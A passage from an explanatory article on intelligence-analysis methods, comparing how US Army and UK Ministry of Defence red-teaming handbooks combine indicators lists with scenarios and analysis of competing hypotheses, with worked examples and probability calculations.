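| CIA assessments from two weeks of July 2014 | 29 | 6 | 1 |
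| National Intelligence Council products posted in July 2014 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 | 1 |

The reviewers judged the papers against the intelligence community's official standards, such as using logical argument and considering alternatives. They rated papers that used structured techniques clearly higher for considering alternatives, and higher by a smaller margin for logic and for distinguishing assumptions from judgments. But the analysts had chosen whether to use a technique, so the papers with techniques may have been better because their analysts were more skilled or had more time, or because their questions invited several answers. The reviewers also knew which papers used techniques, and they did not check whether any paper's judgments proved accurate. They presented the work as a pilot to show how a larger review could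 be done.

Only three of the 63 papers used indicators, and two of those put them in an appendix. The third, a CIA paper that senior policymakers had requested, included a detailed set of indicators for tracking the spread of a certain form of instability. It drew on statistical models and academic case studies. Artner and colleagues thought it a useful guide for specialists but the approach unsuitable for most finished papers. They also warned that such indicators come from historical precedents and so may not signal a break with the past.

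Most of the scenario papers in the 2013 sample gave no concrete signs of which scenario was becoming more likely. Some indicators in scenario papers were so general that they would be hard to detect or measure. Analysts can't use the Validator without a list of indicators, and they can't sensibly rate the likelihood of an event that they have only vaguely described.

The thesis *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* reviewed existing research on twelve core techniques. It found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: the analysis of competing hypotheses, brainstorming and devil's advocacy, in which someone argues against the prevailing view. Indicators lists are not among the three. The thesis also found that weighing evidence appeared to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 graduate students gave a similar result. This counts against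 treating all changed indicators as equal. It also raises some doubt about keeping or discarding indicators by their number of "unlikely" ratings, although 21 students are too few to settle the question.

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have directly tested an indicators list or the Validator, whether by comparing analysts who work with and without a list or by comparing lists that have and haven't been through the Validator. Artner and colleagues proposed experiments in which groups of analysts would use a particular technique and control groups would work without it.

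Testing the ratings would take fewer resources. HSToday recommends back-testing, or checking past data to see whether an indicator and an outcome are related. Researchers could give analysts descriptions of old crises without revealing how they ended, ask them to fill in a matrix, and then check how often the indicators they rated "highly likely" and "highly unlikely" had appeared.

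## Indicators combined with scenarios and competing hypotheses in the handbooks

Analysts need a set of scenarios before they can use the Validator, and they need a way to judge which scenario is best supported once indicators begin to appear. Scenario methods supply the scenarios, and analysts later use the indicators they wrote for each one to see which is emerging. The analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) helps analysts weigh the evidence they already have, and indicators help them decide what evidence to look for next.

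Versions 7 and 9 of the US Army's red-team handbook teach readers to combine indicators with scenarios and with competing hypotheses, but the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) links indicators only to scenarios. The Army's University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS) published version 6 in 2012, version 7, titled *Red Teaming Handbook*, in 2015, and version 9 in about 2018. UFMCS notes in all three that the contents are not official doctrine.

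### Alternative futures analysis

Analysts use alternative futures analysis when a situation is too complex or uncertain to trust a single forecast. In version 7, UFMCS has the team interview experts and officials to settle on the central question, then gather a group to brainstorm forces that could affect the answer. The group picks the two most critical and uncertain forces and turns each into an axis with opposite endpoints, such as fast and slow economic growth. The axes cross to form four quadrants, each representing a possible future, and the team writes a vivid story of how each future could come about. UFMCS adds that the team can develop signposts or indicators, but does not explain how to derive them from the stories.

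The UK Ministry of Defence illustrates the same method with the future of a country in ten years' time. One axis runs from a unified state to a federalised one, and the other from a secular society to a religious one. The ministry suggests turning the account of how each scenario came about into signposts, but gives none for this example. An analyst might choose these, which all concern family law:

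| Scenario | Possible indicator |
|---|---|
| Unified and secular | The national parliament passes a civil family code for the whole country |
| Unified and religious | The national parliament passes a religious family code for the whole country |
| Federalised and secular | The provinces take control of family law, and most adopt civil codes |
| Federalised and religious | The provinces take control of family law, and most adopt religious codes |

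Each indicator depends on both axes, so it separates its scenario from the other three. But all four would probably appear late, since politicians would be unlikely to rewrite family law before settling the larger struggle over the state. Earlier signs tend to concern only one axis. For example, victories for regional parties in provincial elections would suggest a federalised state but reveal little about religion.

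Such signs are still useful in combination. Suppose the four scenarios start out equally likely, and regional parties have an 80% chance of winning most provinces in either federalised scenario and a 20% chance in either unified one. If they win, the probability of each federalised scenario rises from 25% to 40%, and that of each unified one falls to 10%. Suppose enrolment in religious schools then rises sharply, which has an 80% chance in either religious scenario and a 20% chance in either secular one. If the two signs are independent within each scenario, the probability of the federalised religious scenario rises to 64%. The two scenarios that match only one of the signs are at 16% each, and the unified secular one is at 4%.

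The CIA's instruction to write a separate list for each scenario is awkward here because each of these indicators belongs on two lists. It would be simpler to keep one list for each axis and use the four scenario lists only for indicators that depend on both axes.

The four quadrants cover every combination of the endpoints, but they leave out anything not on an axis, such as a foreign invasion, which might matter more to this country than religion or federalism. The ministry suggests repeating the exercise with other pairs of factors, such as the strength of the armed forces and the state of the economy. This helps, but three pairs would produce twelve scenarios, and few teams could keep twelve lists of indicators up to date.

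### The cone of plausibility

The UK Ministry of Defence recommends the cone of plausibility instead when analysts have a clearer idea of what is driving a situation. The team states the problem and a timescale, then brainstorms political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental drivers. It selects the four to six that matter most, writes an assumption about how each will develop, and notes the likely effect. These assumptions and effects make up the mainline scenario, which the team considers most likely.

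The team then produces other scenarios by changing the assumptions. It makes roughly half of them more positive for a good case or more negative for a bad case. For a wildcard scenario, it changes one or two drivers to reflect an unlikely event with a large effect. According to the ministry, a "final benefit" is that analysts can develop the assumptions and effects into indicators.

Its worked example, on the stability of an imaginary country called Fantasia over the next 12 months, stops before that point. Putting the assumptions from its four scenarios side by side shows which would make good indicators:

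| Driver | Mainline | Good case | Bad case | Wildcard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace talks | Stall | Make substantial progress | Stall | Succeed |
| Government | Stays in power | Stays in power | Stays in power | Falls |
| Unemployment in the south | Rises markedly | Rises markedly | Reaches mass levels | Rises markedly |
| Oil exports | Rise gradually | Rise gradually | Rise gradually | Rise gradually |
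| Foreign investment | Rises slowly | Rises clearly | Rises markedly | Rises slowly |
| Sectarian tensions | High but stable | Fall | Not included | Relations stable |
| Summer drought | Not included | Not included | Severe | Not included |

Oil exports have no diagnosticity because they rise gradually in every scenario. The government's survival distinguishes only the wildcard from the other scenarios. A jump in foreign investment would fit both the good and bad cases. Its inclusion in the bad case is probably a mistake, since the effect listed beside it is armed conflict between militias, but an analyst who copied the assumptions into a list of indicators would include the mistake.

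Some of this overlap is inevitable. If the good case changes only half of the mainline assumptions, analysts cannot use the other half to tell the two scenarios apart. The ministry's advice to keep the same drivers throughout helps analysts compare the scenarios row by row, much as they would in the Validator.

In this example, the effects would make better indicators than the assumptions. Violent clashes between north and south increase in the mainline scenario, decrease in the good case and stop in the wildcard. In the bad case, militias in the south fight each other. An analyst could learn more from a monthly count of violent incidents, sorted by who was fighting, than from any row in the table.

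Unlike the four quadrants, the scenarios in a cone do not cover every combination of their drivers. For example, none of the cone's four scenarios describes a severe drought in Fantasia while the peace talks are making good progress.

### Working backwards from an unlikely event

A high-impact/low-probability analysis starts with an event that most analysts consider unlikely but that would have serious consequences. In version 7, UFMCS tells the team to define the event, devise one or more plausible pathways to it, and add triggers such as a leader's sudden illness. The team brainstorms further triggers, then identifies a set of indicators for each pathway. Finally, it looks for factors that would deflect a bad outcome or encourage a good one.

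"What If?" analysis is similar, but the team assumes the event has already happened and pays less attention to its consequences. The team chooses triggers, builds a chain of argument, and works backwards to determine what must have happened at each stage. After settling on one or more scenarios, it lists indicators for each, considers the consequences, and monitors the indicators periodically. The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies shortened this procedure in version 9 but kept the indicator list and the monitoring.

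Thinking backwards from an outcome is a good way to find necessary indicators. For example, provincial garrisons must travel to the capital before they can seize it. While they are still away, analysts can rule out that kind of coup, but not one by the presidential guard. If analysts put the chance of a coup at 3%, divided equally among three pathways, ruling out one pathway lowers the chance only to about 2%. Analysts should therefore record which pathway each indicator belongs to, so that they don't take reassuring news about one as reassurance about all of them.

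UFMCS expects that reviewing these indicators will help a red team counter the prevailing view that the event is highly unlikely. The review will help if the indicators start to appear, but if they stay absent even though sources are well placed to report them, it should make the team more confident in that view. The deflecting factors would be a natural source for the CIA's optional second list, which covers signs that a development is not emerging. For example, if better pay for junior officers would make a coup less likely, a pay rise for them would go on that list.

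The UK Ministry of Defence uses the same two names for quick exercises that test a plan. In its "What If?" analysis, the team draws a diagram of the plan's possible gains and losses and the risks of each. In its high-impact/low-probability analysis, the team takes two to four factors, such as the weather or enemy morale, and imagines extremely good and bad developments in each. Neither exercise includes a step for indicators. This is reasonable for a team that needs to improve a plan quickly, but the team would have no list of warning signs once the plan was under way.

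### Analysis of competing hypotheses

In ACH, analysts write the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side. They take one item at a time and mark it as consistent, inconsistent or not applicable for each hypothesis. They then look for the hypotheses with the least evidence against them. They focus on inconsistent evidence because people tend to rely on evidence that supports their preferred explanation but fits others just as well. Finally, they check how much the result depends on a few items that might be wrong or planted.

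In version 9, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies gives an imaginary example in which a red team asks which of five suspects bombed a checkpoint. An inconsistent item scores −1, and any other item scores 0. The team multiplies each score by ratings from 0 to 2 for the item's credibility and its relevance:

| Evidence | Credibility × relevance | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 | Suspect 4 | Suspect 5 |
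|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects 1, 2, 3 and 5 watched the checkpoint | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Suspects 3, 4 and 5 complained in the news about restrictions on movement | 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An intercept links suspects 4 and 5 to acquiring a detonator | 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | −6 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

Suspects 3 and 4 would tie at −1 without the weights. The version 7 procedure has no weights, only a tally of consistent and inconsistent items. The change is probably an improvement, given what the thesis *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* found about the value of weighing evidence.

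Suspect 5 comes out as the most likely bomber, but the totals make the case look stronger than it is. Suspect 3 loses four points only because no intercept mentions suspect 3, who may have used another phone. Suspects 4 and 5 may also have worked together, and the matrix has no column for that possibility.

The most useful indicators here would separate suspect 5 from suspect 4, the next most likely. Another intercept in which the two discuss detonators would fit both hypotheses and so would not help. A second bombing of the same kind while suspect 5 was in custody would be strong evidence against the hypothesis that suspect 5 acted alone. The fourteenth of UFMCS's fifteen steps is to monitor indicators, and the last is to refine the matrix as new information arrives, but its example ends with the scores.

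Version 7 also puts monitoring at the end, but its wording is confusing. UFMCS tells teams to watch for events "both consistent and inconsistent with the full set of hypotheses". Taken literally, this includes events that fit every hypothesis, which cannot help teams choose between them. Events that fit none are much more valuable because they suggest that the true explanation is missing from the matrix, and UFMCS asks teams to explore what could account for them. The Validator has no comparable protection against a missing scenario.

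An earlier step in both versions also produces indicators, although UFMCS does not point this out. In that step, analysts ask what evidence they would expect to see if a hypothesis were true but have not seen. If they would expect an invading army to set up field hospitals and nobody has reported any, field hospitals belong on the list of indicators.

### The ACH matrix and the Validator

The ACH and Validator matrices look almost the same, and both record rough judgments of how well each item fits each hypothesis. Analysts use ACH to compare hypotheses, by rating things already observed or argued and adding up the columns, whereas they use the Validator to compare indicators, by rating events that might never happen and adding up the rows.

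When an indicator appears, analysts could therefore copy its row from the Validator into the ACH matrix. Analysts using ACH can usually find some reason to call an awkward event "consistent" with a hypothesis they favour. The copied ratings would guard against this because they were made before the event. Neither the Army's nor the British ACH procedure includes this step.

Analysts would do well to keep the Validator's finer ratings when they copy the row. Suppose an event has a probability of 90% under hypothesis A and 50% under hypothesis B. An ACH analyst would probably mark it as consistent with both, although it favours A by 1.8 to 1. Five such independent events would together favour A by about 19 to 1 (1.8⁵), but the ACH matrix would still show the two hypotheses tied at zero inconsistencies. The UK Ministry of Defence lets analysts give particularly supportive evidence a double tick,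 but it ranks hypotheses by the amount of inconsistent information, so the extra tick does not affect the ranking.

An experiment on ACH alone would measure how well analysts judge the evidence they have. It could not show whether combining ACH with indicators works, because the combination is supposed to help analysts find better evidence. Analysts might pick the wrong hypothesis from the matrix and still write an indicator that later exposed their mistake. Researchers could test the combination on old crises, as they could test the Validator's ratings. They would have some analysts derive indicators from an ACH matrix and others from brainstorming, then compare how well each set pointed to what happened.

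### How the handbooks changed

The Army's treatment of indicators stayed close to the CIA's from version 6 to version 7 of its handbook. In version 7, UFMCS kept the four steps and still gave no criteria for a good indicator. The indicators entry ends with a sentence about deception checklists that belongs in another entry, and the entry on deception still contains the phrase "this primer".

The University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies made larger changes in version 9. This version describes indicators mainly as a complement to other techniques, including ACH, alternative futures and "What If?" analysis. It also requires each indicator to be unique, valid, observable and collectable, but it does not define these words and leaves out two of Heuer and Pherson's qualities, reliability and stability. It adds a warning that analysts should check their indicators for cognitive bias,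 faulty analogy and underdeveloped theory, but does not describe how.

In another improvement, analysts using version 9 record which indicators have not occurred as well as which have. The added information could be very valuable, but the final step does not use it. Analysts still choose the most likely scenario by counting the indicators that have changed, as the CIA told them to in 2009.

Version 9 also adds a new use for indicators, as a qualitative equivalent to "measures of effectiveness", the Army's term for signs that an operation is having the intended effect. Diagnosticity is a problem here too. In an example from Version 7, soldiers try to reduce popular support for criminals and measure success by the number of valid reports citizens make about them. More reports could mean that people have turned against the criminals, or that there is more crime to report. A staff could distinguish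 the two by also tracking crimes discovered without a citizen's report, such as when a patrol finds a body.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2021 *Red Teaming Handbook* replaced the second edition of the *Red Teaming Guide*, published in January 2013. The older guide was about independent red teams. The ministry now puts more emphasis on a "red team mindset", meaning that individuals and ordinary teams use the techniques in their daily work. The 2021 edition appears to be current, as the government's web page for the handbook listed no successor in April 2026. In its entry for the handbook, the UK Resilience Academy recommends it to civilian as well as military readers.

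Indicators are much less prominent in the British handbook than in the American ones. They have no entry of their own, and the glossary defines neither "indicator" nor "signpost". The last of the eleven steps in the British ACH procedure is a check on how far the conclusions depend on particular items, and no monitoring follows. In the worked example, analysts ask who is behind a series of car bombs in Fantasia's capital and rank a separatist movement first, a military faction second and a neighbouring country's special forces third. They do not ask what they would expect to see next if the separatists were innocent.
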